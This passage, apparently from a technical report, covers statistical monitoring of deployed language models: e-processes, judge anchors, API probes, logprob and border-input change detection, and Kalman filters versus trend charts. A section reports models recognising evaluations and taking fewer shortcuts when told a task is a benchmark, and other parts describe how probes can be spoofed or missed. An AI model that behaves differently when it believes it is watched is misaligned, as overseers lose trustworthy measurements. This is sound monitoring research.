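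Shin and colleagues tested the method on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that the team's normal average was −1 or lower. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it detected an improvement in early 2015, during the season LeBron James returned. An operator could use the same method on a judge's marks out of ten, since it requires only bounded scores and not a known distribution.

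The operator can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by starting the bets with smaller and smaller amounts that add up to at most $1. Later bets then have further to grow, so late shifts take longer to detect. For example, suppose the bet at reply j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars and the alarm sounds when any bet reaches $20. The simple formula then gives a lag of about 630 replies for a shift after 1,000 replies and about 1,150 for a shift after a million.

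Most model versions stay in service for a limited time, so an operator may not need a permanent guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called "error over patience", which divides the probability of an error by the expected monitoring time. Suppose a version gives 90,000 replies on average before the operator replaces it, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm in that time. The total must then reach 90,000/0.1 = 900,000, which gives a lag of about 510 replies.

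An extension of the method to many streams controls the false discovery rate relative to monitoring time. Each stream needs less evidence when several show signs of change together. With 500 metrics, a metric that rises alone must reach 500 times the threshold for one stream, but if five rise together, each needs only 100 times that threshold. This suits language models because one faulty update often affects several behaviours at once.

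### When the judge has changed

None of these guarantees covers an alarm about the wrong thing. Stratifying by request type helps with changes in traffic, but a change in the judge needs another remedy because it can alter the scores for every type at once.

Li proposes keeping a set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and having the current judge rescore them regularly. The items and their labels never change, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

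Li's monitor runs two groups of e-processes. The main group bets that the quality of new items has fallen in some combination of topic and quality measure. The anchor group bets that the gap between judge and humans has risen or fallen. Each group has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor then decides what has changed:

- If neither group raises an alarm, it reports no change.
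- If the anchor group raises an alarm before the main group, or no more than W items after it, the monitor blames the judge. It does the same if only the anchor group raises an alarm.
- Otherwise, it blames the system, meaning the product that the judge scores.

The waiting period W gives the slower anchor evidence time to arrive. If the judge and the product have both changed, the correct verdict under this rule is "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The operator then has to recalibrate the judge before looking for a decline in the product.

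### Two staged judge changes

Li built streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (replies from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the first 300 items in each stream. In one test, Li then switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, with most average scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. This reduced most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

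The monitor rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. Li compared the e-process with two other detectors on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling z-test, compares a recent average with the baseline at the 5% level after each new score. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold that Li set using 60 separate streams without any change. The table gives results from 60 runs per condition, with the median lag (in items) in brackets.

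| Detector and dataset | False alarms when nothing changed | New judge model caught | Stricter prompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, HelpSteer2 | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) |
| E-process, TL;DR | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) |
| Rolling z-test, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) |
| Rolling z-test, TL;DR | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) |
| Page–Hinkley, HelpSteer2 | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) |
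| Page–Hinkley, TL;DR | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) |

The z-test was the fastest detector, but its alarms were unreliable. It could raise a false alarm up to 240 times per run, because the 5% limit on false alarms applied to each test separately. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs, and these early alarms account for all of its misses.

The Page–Hinkley test kept its false alarms within the intended 10%, but it was nearly useless for detecting the subtler change. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm no more often when the judge model had changed than when nothing had. A CUSUM on the anchor scores, tuned to a shift of this size, might have done better, but Li did not try one. The e-process's 3% false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 60 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 11%.

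The e-process's lags look long partly because only every fifth item provided evidence. Its median lag of 370 items for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 corresponds to about 74 anchor scores.

### Telling the judge from the system

The stricter prompt was the harder test of the verdicts because it made the product seem worse. The monitor wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs when W was 50 items, and in 10 when W was 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt had a larger effect, the number fell from 5 to 0. With a longer wait, the monitor still wrongly blames the judge no more than 10% of the time, but it takes longer to blame the system correctly.

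The new judge model never caused the monitor to raise a false alarm about the system. Li notes that this is partly by design, because the main group tests only for declines in quality and a more lenient judge raises the scores.

With too few anchors, the method usually mistook a change in the judge for a change in the system. Li simulated a change in the judge alone that lowered scores by 0.25, with W set to 50. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the monitor attributed the drop to the system in none of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 5 of the 60 TL;DR runs. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it did so in 48 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 TL;DR runs. The median lag of the anchor alarm rose from 120 items to 420 on HelpSteer2 and from 140 to 440 on TL;DR, so the main alarm usually came first. With this smaller anchor set and less frequent rescoring, the monitor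 also detected the new judge model in only 7% of runs on each dataset.

The same problem would occur in the running example. Suppose the imperfect judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8%, so that it flags 9.4% of normal replies instead of 6.5%. The main CUSUM would raise an alarm after roughly 820 replies. An e-process on the anchors would need to rescore about 370 items that people had labelled normal, which would take 1,850 replies if one item is rescored every five replies. The operator could avoid this wait by rescoring all the anchors as soon as the main alarm sounds. With 980 normal anchors, the expected number of false flags would rise from 49 to 78, an increase of more than four standard deviations.

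When the product got worse and the judge stayed the same, Li's monitor correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs. It wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in two runs on each dataset and missed it in the rest. This version of the monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

### What the anchors cannot detect

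The study has one author, and its streams are only partly realistic. The scores came from real judges, but Li chose when the judge changed and simulated each decline in the product by drawing more low-quality items. The judge scored each item once under each condition, and the streams reused those scores. An unchanged judge therefore gave each anchor the same score every time, and Li knew the exact average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.

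A live judge may score the same item differently each time, so the operator has to estimate the normal gap. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the e-process will eventually raise an alarm even if the judge hasn't changed. A judge whose scores follow a weekly cycle, like GPT-4o's on the physics problem, could also set off the anchor alarm. The operator can reduce both risks by measuring the normal gap over several weeks and allowing a small margin around it.

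The human labels can also become outdated if people's standards for a good reply change, and an operator might then blame the judge for departing from them. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The anchors are also pooled across topics, so a change that affects only how the judge scores code, for example, would be harder to catch.

Anchors contain only old replies, so they can't show when an unchanged judge scores a new version's replies wrongly because of their writing style. The main alarm then sounds while the anchor scores stay steady, and the monitor attributes the change to the system even though the model's disposition is the same. Edits to the system prompt, server faults and changes in traffic within a topic can also produce the "system" verdict. Before concluding that the disposition has shifted, the operator has to rule out these causes and have people label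 some of the new version's replies.

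## Fixed probes as an alternative to reading logs

A probe is a fixed prompt that someone sends repeatedly to a deployed model to see whether its answers change. Because the prompts stay the same, the results don't need to be corrected for changes in what users ask. Anyone who can call the model through an API can send probes, including a customer or a regulator with no access to the provider's logs.

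The sender can also choose situations in which each reply is more informative. If the shift in the running example multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false claim by the same factor in every situation, then on prompts designed to elicit agreement, the rate might rise from 30% to 57% instead of from 2% to 6%. Each reply would provide about 0.16 nats of evidence, six times as much as an average reply in the log, and the detection lag given by the simple formula would fall from 430 replies to 72.

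Probes miss any situation they don't reproduce. A single question in a fresh conversation can't show how the model behaves after 80 turns, or with a user's files and live tools. Probes sent through Anthropic's API in spring 2026 would have missed all three Claude Code faults, because the faults didn't affect the API. A probe can include a long, fixed conversation history, but someone has to think of that history, and the model being tested might never have produced the earlier replies in it.

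Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some servers. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing error, a single probe would have had an 84% chance of reaching an unaffected server.

### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, or to the same API at two times. The test then measures how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If replies match more often within each sample than between the samples, the two sources probably differ. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the auditor shuffles replies between the samples many times and recalculates the gap each time.

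With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three-quarters of the time (median power 77.4%), with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (models as served by particular providers) for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

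*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power against quantised versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually near 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. It also found large differences between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, so different serving software can trigger the test.

### Reading the probabilities of one token

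Some APIs return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the model's most likely next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the top token from 61% to 54%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 2,600 from each version to measure that difference to within a fifth of its size. With logprobs, ten requests to each version are enough if the logprob varies by 0.05 between identical requests.

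Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return. The logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at temperature zero. To compare two periods, they therefore average each token's logprob over several requests in each period, then take the mean absolute difference between the averages. Shuffling the requests between the periods again shows how large a difference chance could produce.

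The methods were compared on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, removing some weights or adding random noise. Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model than to one between two samples from the same model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

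| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, since the 95% intervals for the top two AUCs overlap widely. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so it takes ten hours to collect the ten requests per side that the benchmark used. The method also needs an API that returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned them.

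They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They didn't know when the models had changed, so they had no known changes against which to calibrate an alarm. They compared each 24 hourly samples with the next 24, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule misses many of the small changes that the method could detect on the benchmark.

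The rule found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of them involved models with openly published weights. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius said it makes changes regularly, but no provider confirmed a specific one. The study therefore can't establish how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the rule missed.

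### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for logprobs by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. Before choosing a token, the model computes a number called a logit for each candidate. If only two tokens, A and B, have a realistic chance, the probability of A at temperature T is

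probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

where the gap is A's logit minus B's. Suppose the two are tied and a small update raises the gap to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises only from 50% to 51.2%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it rises from 50% to 99.3%. An ordinary prompt with a gap of 2 is useless at that low temperature, because the model answers A practically every time, before and after the update.

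Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and rounding differences between batches make near-ties behave like ties. The researchers search for border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. The search would be much harder if servers used arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, but identical requests would then always get the same answer, so a different answer would reveal a change.

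For monitoring, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier answers to each input. It reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded version of the same benchmark and cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in the provider Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The entry confirms the cause and date of that alarm, but replacing a whole model is an easy change to detect. The alarm rule required the answers to stay different for at least four days, so it would have missed the misconfigured servers that affected Claude Opus for three days in August 2025.

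Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* also reports that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature approaches zero. At exactly zero the number is different, for unexplained reasons. Many providers may therefore treat zero as a special case, so the results of temperature-zero probes may not apply to users who get replies at another temperature.

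### A change in outputs or a change in the model

These tests detect changes in a model's output, which can have causes other than a change in its weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AgentProv* with five open models. They kept the weights the same but added a system prompt, which was a single space, one short sentence or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model equality testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, and the single space was enough in three of the five models. The outputs had changed in those 10 cases, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

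Their own method tests which tool a model picks when several would work equally well, such as three calendar services. It gives the model 20 such tasks, 50 times each, and compares the choices with those of a trusted copy. It flagged only 1 of the 15 cases with added system prompts, yet it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in another test. Tool choice therefore seems to depend more on the weights than on the surrounding text. But when half the requests went to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test accepted the mixture as GPT-4o, so it could also miss a fault that affects a minority of requests.

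A real change in the weights may not change the disposition that matters to the operator. The logprob method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would probably leave the rate of agreement with false claims very close to 2%. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3 on code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. Because training affects the whole model, a one-letter prompt can reveal an update, but the alarm doesn't indicate which behaviour has changed.

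A shift in disposition during a session doesn't change the model itself, so a probe in a fresh conversation will get the same answers as before. Unchanged answers are good evidence against a new model version, but no evidence against a shift within a session. Probes can also miss some changes to the whole service. For example, a probe that checks only the first token of a reply would miss a change that shortens replies without affecting that token.

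### Testing a chosen behaviour

A test for a shift in disposition has to score the behaviour itself. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the old and the current version and score both replies from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. They then bet against "no change", as in an e-process, by updating the gambler's wealth after each prompt:

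new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(current version's score)) / e^ε

Here φ is a function that a small neural network learns from the scores on earlier prompts, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance how the behaviour might change. Its values stay between −½ and ½. The tolerance, ε, is the largest change the auditor will ignore, measured as the biggest difference in the average of φ that such a network could find. As before, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20 times its initial value.

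The researchers tested the method on three open models whose safety training they had partly undone by fine-tuning. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes in Llama 3's toxicity. When it compared a model with itself, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, and its toxicity rose. The most toxic version, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone else had trained to refuse less. To choose their test's tolerance, the researchers measured how much Llama 3's toxicity scores changed when they changed only its sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run.

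A tolerance greatly delays the alarm when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, the best possible bet without a tolerance would increase the gambler's log wealth by about 0.011 nats per prompt, and the alarm would sound after about 280 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01, or roughly one percentage point, subtracts 0.01 nats per prompt, so the alarm would take about 3,600 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.02, the gambler would lose money on average and the alarm would probably never sound, even though the real difference of four points is twice the tolerance. Tempting prompts, with rates of 30% and 57%, would reduce the wait to about 41 prompts without a tolerance and 47 with a tolerance of 0.01.

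Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which alter behaviour only after a particular trigger. The test needs a reliable score, which may be hard to devise for behaviour such as deception. It also needs the old version's replies, which an operator has to collect before that version goes out of service.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a probe. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those runs.

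Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested. Such a score means readings from inside the model linked this awareness to a specific choice, but cheema argues that Anthropic did not adequately estimate how much the awareness changed behaviour or in which direction.

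peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one task that tempted models to take a shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

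If a model always recognises a probe and responds in the same way, the measured rate will be wrong, but changes in it may still be informative. Comparisons between versions are riskier. Fable 5.2 seemed to take shortcuts less than a seventh as often as Fable 5.1 with the benchmark line, but about three-fifths as often without it. An operator who used easily recognised probes would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Prompts taken from real conversations should be harder for a model to identify as tests.

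A provider could also recognise probes and treat them differently from other requests. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. It passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 it had not seen. They recommend keeping some probes private and replacing them regularly. Each new probe needs a baseline, so the auditor should collect answers to a large pool of probes in advance and use a few at a time.

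### Using probes to calibrate a filter

Probes can give a log-based filter approximate dates on which the model changed. Suppose the operator believes that one in ten detected changes in output involves a shift in disposition. When a probe raises an alarm, the operator can set the filter's probability of a shift to 10%. If the disposition did shift, the filter will reach 99% after about 250 more replies, compared with about 500 without the probe. The operator would have to estimate the one-in-ten figure by having people label replies from before and after each past change.

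Knowing when a model changed also makes it possible to test a filter on real data. A company whose software used the redirected Mistral model in January 2026 could run the filter on its old logs and count the replies between the change and the alarm. It would first have to use labelled replies to confirm that the behaviour being scored changed too. Several changes of different sizes would make a better test than one complete replacement.

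Periods without probe alarms help an operator interpret the alarms that a detector raises on old logs. If sensitive probes showed no change at the time, a new model version probably did not cause the alarm. The cause could still be a change within sessions, in the users or in the judge. The operator can also use these periods to estimate the judge's normal variation, provided the judge stayed the same throughout.

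Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimated roughly how often models change by monitoring endpoints for a combined 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or one per endpoint every 14 months. For a service that gives 1,000 replies a day, that is one change in about 420,000 replies, close to the one shift in 396,000 normal replies assumed for the filter in the running example. But the count leaves out small changes and shifts within sessions, and it includes changes in output that may not have affected any disposition of interest.

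Probe results can't replace the filter's emission probabilities. If agreement with false claims rises from 30% to 57% on prompts that encourage it, the rate in ordinary traffic might rise from 2% to 6%, or it might hardly change. People still have to label ordinary replies from before and after the change to find out.

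## Filters compared with simple trend monitoring

An operator using a filter must choose a transition model and an emission model and fit both to data. This work is worthwhile only if the filter detects shifts sooner, or raises fewer false alarms, than simple trend monitoring. Li describes the industry standard as a rolling average tested repeatedly against a baseline, so filters should be compared with that method.

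### Three ways to watch a trend

A rolling mean gives equal weight to the last W scores and none to older ones. In the running example, suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever the last 264 replies contain at least 15 cases. By a standard approximation for rolling counts, the average run length is about 100,000 replies, the same as for the CUSUM with a threshold of 7.2. After a shift to 6%, the expected number of cases in the window rises from about 5 to about 16. The alarm comes after roughly 250 replies, compared with 245 for the CUSUM.

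That window suits only one size of shift. If the rate rises to 4% instead, a full window contains 10 or 11 cases on average, so the alarm goes off only when cases happen to cluster. This takes roughly 1,300 replies, compared with roughly 800 for the CUSUM tuned for a rise to 6%.

An exponentially weighted average has no sharp cut-off. Each new score gets a weight α, and the weights of all earlier scores shrink by a factor of 1 − α:

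new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new score

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) points out that this recursion needs only the current average, not the past values. People often describe the shrinking weights by their half-life, the number of observations after which a score counts half as much as it did at first. With α at 0.095, the half-life is about seven observations.

A fitted slope shows whether the rate is rising. The operator fits a straight line to the recent daily rates and raises an alarm if it is steeper than chance would explain. Suppose the rate climbs from 2% to 6% over 100 days, or 0.04 percentage points a day, and a perfect judge scores 1,000 replies a day. A slope fitted to 14 days has a standard error of about 0.03 points a day, so the rise is hard to distinguish from noise. With 30 days, the standard error is about 0.009 and the rise is clear. If the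 rate instead jumps suddenly from 2% to 6%, the slope returns to zero once the whole window lies after the jump, even though the behaviour is still three times as common as before. An operator should therefore use a slope alongside an average.

### When the trend line is already the filter

The Kalman filter described earlier assumes what *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) calls the local-level model. If the step and noise variances are constant, the filter's gain converges to a value that depends only on their ratio.

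Let q be the variance of the step divided by the variance of the noise. Let V be the variance of the filter's prediction just before a new observation, also divided by the variance of the noise. According to *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025), the settled filter satisfies two equations:

K = V / (V + 1)

V = K + q

The first is the usual formula for the gain. In the second, K is the uncertainty that remains after an update, and q is the uncertainty that the next step adds. Rearranging the first equation gives V = K/(1 − K). Substituting this into the second and multiplying through by 1 − K gives K² + qK − q = 0, so

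K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

For q = 0.01, the gain K settles at about 0.095. The update rule, new m = m + K × (y − m), is the same as (1 − K) × m + K × y, which is an exponentially weighted average with α equal to K. Once the gain has settled, the two methods produce the same number after every observation, so the same alarm threshold triggers at the same observations on both. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) describes the two methods as asymptotically equivalent when observations arrive at constant intervals.

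The gain also determines how quickly the estimate follows a change. The share of a sudden step still missing from the estimate after n observations is (1 − K)^n. With a gain of 0.095, this falls to 10% after about 23 observations. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts the gain into a time constant, −1/ln(1 − K), which here is ten observations. When the level is stable, the estimate is about as smooth as a plain average of the last 20 observations.

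A filter that adjusts slowly to a change can still show that the rate has risen long before it shows by how much. In the earlier Kalman example, with 1,000 replies a day and a gain of 0.20, a jump from 2% to 6% moved the estimate to only 2.8% after one day. But while the rate stays at 2%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, so an alarm threshold three standard deviations above normal sits at 2.44%. After the jump, the estimate would cross that threshold on the first day about 97% of the time.

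The methods differ slightly at the start. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes the one-dimensional Kalman filter as a weighted average whose weight changes over time. A filter with no prior knowledge of the level gives the first observation a weight of 1, then lowers the weight towards K. A weighted average can do something similar by rescaling its weights to sum to 1 from the beginning. For q = 0.01, the tenth observation gets a weight of 12.7% in the filter and 15.1% in the average. By the fortieth observation, the weights differ by less than 2%.

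When an operator tracks one score from a steady volume of logs, and the underlying disposition drifts slowly, the only advantage of a Kalman filter is therefore a principled way to choose the smoothing weight α.

### What a filter can add

The equivalence depends on constant noise, but real traffic is uneven. Suppose the service gives 1,000 replies on a weekday but only 100 on a Sunday. The Sunday rate has ten times the noise variance, so the Kalman filter lowers its gain from 0.20 to about 0.025. Now suppose 6 of the 100 Sunday replies are cases. Chance alone produces 6 or more on about one normal Sunday in 65. The filter raises its estimate from 2% to 2.1%, while an average with a fixed daily weight rises to 2.8% and may set off a false alarm. The operator can avoid most of this problem without a filter by weighting each day by its number of replies.

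A filter gives new scores more weight after a gap in the data. If logging fails for five days, the filter keeps its last estimate, but the uncertainty grows each day because the level may have moved. When scores return, the gain for the first day is 0.34 instead of 0.20. A weighted average behaves similarly if it discounts old scores by elapsed time rather than by number of observations, and it gives the first day a weight of about 0.44. Neither method can show whether the outage and a shift in the level had the same cause.

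A filter can also combine several scores. Suppose the operator scores three behaviours, each of which rises from 2% to 6% in the shifted state, and that the scores are independent given the state. Together they provide 0.080 nats per reply, so the simple formula for detection lag gives 144 replies, down from 430 with one score. Three separate detectors would each need an average run length of 300,000 to keep the total number of false alarms the same. Each would then have a lag of about 470 replies by the same formula, although the fastest of the three would usually raise an alarm sooner.

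The improvement comes from combining the scores, which a trend line can also do. With equal rates, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total number of cases, so a chart of that total contains the same evidence. Combining the scores is also risky, because a filter designed for all three behaviours to change together loses an average of 0.011 nats per reply when only one changes, and may never raise the alarm. To catch such a change, the operator would have to add a hidden state for each behaviour that might shift by itself.

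A filter can also use update dates directly. The operator can set the Kalman filter to allow for a larger step on the day of a release. Raising the standard deviation of that day's step from 0.1 to 2 points raises the gain to 0.95, so after a jump to 6%, the estimate reaches 5.8% in one day. Restarting an ordinary average with each new version gives a similar result.

A filter states an uncertainty that changes with the data, and this is its hardest advantage to reproduce on a chart. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* names this as the benefit of the Kalman filter, and simplicity as the benefit of the weighted average. In the example, the filter's standard error grows from its normal 0.20 points to 0.30 after five days without scores. A plain trend line stays flat during the same outage, which may look like evidence that nothing has happened.

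### What a filter can lose

The filter's stated uncertainty is reliable only if the transition model is accurate. If the operator assumes that the level moves by about 0.01 points a day when it really moves by about 0.1, the gain settles at 0.022. The filter then reports a standard error of 0.07 points, although its typical error is about 0.47. A weighted average with the same weight would be just as inaccurate, but it would not include a false margin of error.

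An error in the emission model can do more damage. As shown earlier, a filter built on the false assumption of a perfect judge can give a shift a probability of almost 90% after 200 normal replies. A trend line avoids this error if the operator sets its limit from past flags. The 6.5% baseline then already includes the judge's usual false positives, so the operator does not need to know the error rates.

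A filter fitted to too little data can have hidden states that do not improve its predictions. In half of the fits by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, a model with a single state predicted best. Such a model has no changes of state to track, and its estimate is close to an ordinary success rate for each kind of task.

A hidden state may be hard to act on even if it improves predictions. An engineer who learns that a model has probably entered "state 2" must still find out what that means for users. A chart showing that false agreement has risen from 2% to 6% needs much less explanation.

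### Better probabilities, but not better rankings

Song and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a filter with a moving average on language-model output, tracking models' reasoning on mathematics problems. They evaluated each method's estimated probability of a right answer using the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. When both methods used only a numerical score as input, the two-state filter's Brier score was 0.01 to 0.18 lower than the moving average's, depending on the model and problem set.

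Part of this gain probably came from calibrating the scores on labelled solutions rather than from tracking a state over time. A method that calibrated only the latest score was harder to beat, which the paper lists as a limitation in several settings.

For raising alarms, the order of a filter's probabilities matters more than their exact values. Suppose an operator squares every probability in a filter's output. The probabilities are now badly calibrated, but their order is unchanged, so squaring the alarm threshold as well produces the same alarms at the same moments. Better calibration therefore helps an operator decide whether an alarm justifies a resource-intensive response, but it does not shorten the detection lag at a given false-alarm rate.

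The ranking results were mixed, even when the filter also used features of the text. This combined filter was clearly better than the moving average at ranking right solutions above wrong ones on the hardest MATH-500 problems, but on two other problem sets the difference could have been due to chance. Compared with another baseline, which summarised the scores over time, the combined filter was clearly better in one setting, clearly worse in two and about equal in another.

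Song and colleagues also used filters to stop solutions early when they seemed likely to fail. On a set of olympiad problems, the filters that read the text avoided about 48% to 55% of the computation used on wrong solutions, but they also stopped 45% to 51% of the right ones. Stopping a random half of all solutions before they began would work about as well.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

Filters and trend lines both need a definition of normal behaviour, but a model's normal behaviour may change for good reasons. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulated group of five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents asked one another 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on these ten questions, roughly the level of guessing. Agents that gave more weight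 to recent memories did much better, so their changing behaviour was a sign of learning.

The researchers summarised the whole group's answers as one number per round and set alarm limits a few standard deviations above and below its average. With a fixed baseline, taken from rounds 100 to 300, this method repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned. With an adaptive baseline, recalculated from the previous 200 rounds, the number stayed mostly within the limits. However, an adaptive baseline can also hide a slow change that the operator would want to know about.

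Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor, and it does apply to filters. A two-state filter with a normal rate of 2% has a fixed baseline. If an update deliberately reduces false agreement to 1%, the filter will need a new normal rate, or it will respond too slowly if the rate later returns to 2%. A Kalman filter that uses its current estimate as the normal level has an adaptive baseline. An operator can run one monitor of each kind and reset the fixed one only after people have reviewed and accepted a change.

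The simulation does not test live monitoring, because the method that reduced the group's answers to one number used data from all rounds at once. The position of each point therefore depended partly on answers the agents had not yet given.

### A Kalman filter on production agents

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, July 2026) proposes tracking the health of agents with a Kalman filter. It combines 20 signals into a health index from 0 to 100 and records forecasts of the index for agents in commercial use over 15 days. The table gives the average forecast error in points. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the other two methods, and the last row assumes that the index will not change.

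| Forecasting method | 2 hours ahead | 8 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.480 | 1.228 | 2.881 |
| Kalman | 0.562 | 2.161 | 2.870 |
| Combined | 0.438 | 1.595 | 1.972 |
| No change | not given | 1.229 | not given |

Across 13,446 eight-hour forecasts per method, the Kalman filter's error was 76% larger than the error from assuming no change. The exponential method matched the no-change forecast almost exactly. Neither of these two was useful when the index moved a lot. In the 88 cases where it changed by at least five points, the exponential forecast was off by 5.95 points on average and the no-change forecast by 5.87.

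The exponential method predicted a fall in the index every time, and it was correct in the 76.8% of cases where the index fell. The Kalman filter predicted a rise 99.7% of the time and got the direction right in 15.5% of cases. Liu argues from this difference in accuracy that the exponential method is still the better source of warnings, but a method that always predicts a fall can't distinguish an agent that is about to deteriorate from one that isn't.

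These results do not contradict the equivalence between the two methods, because Liu used neither in its basic form. Liu's Kalman filter extrapolated a trend, whereas a filter for a slowly moving level predicts that the level will stay the same. The stored exponential forecasts came from a version that assumed decay. The study is best read as an example of how a bad transition model can make forecasts worse, since a filter that projected a continued rise in the index did worse than no model.

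The study provides little evidence about shifts in disposition. For privacy reasons, its index excludes conversation text and relies on signals such as restarts, repeated tool calls and database size, so it could not detect a rise in agreement with false claims. The study tests forecasts and does not measure how long a change takes to detect. Liu also gives the number of times the agents' health deteriorated as two, four, nine and 51 in different places, so there is no firm list of events against which to check an alarm.

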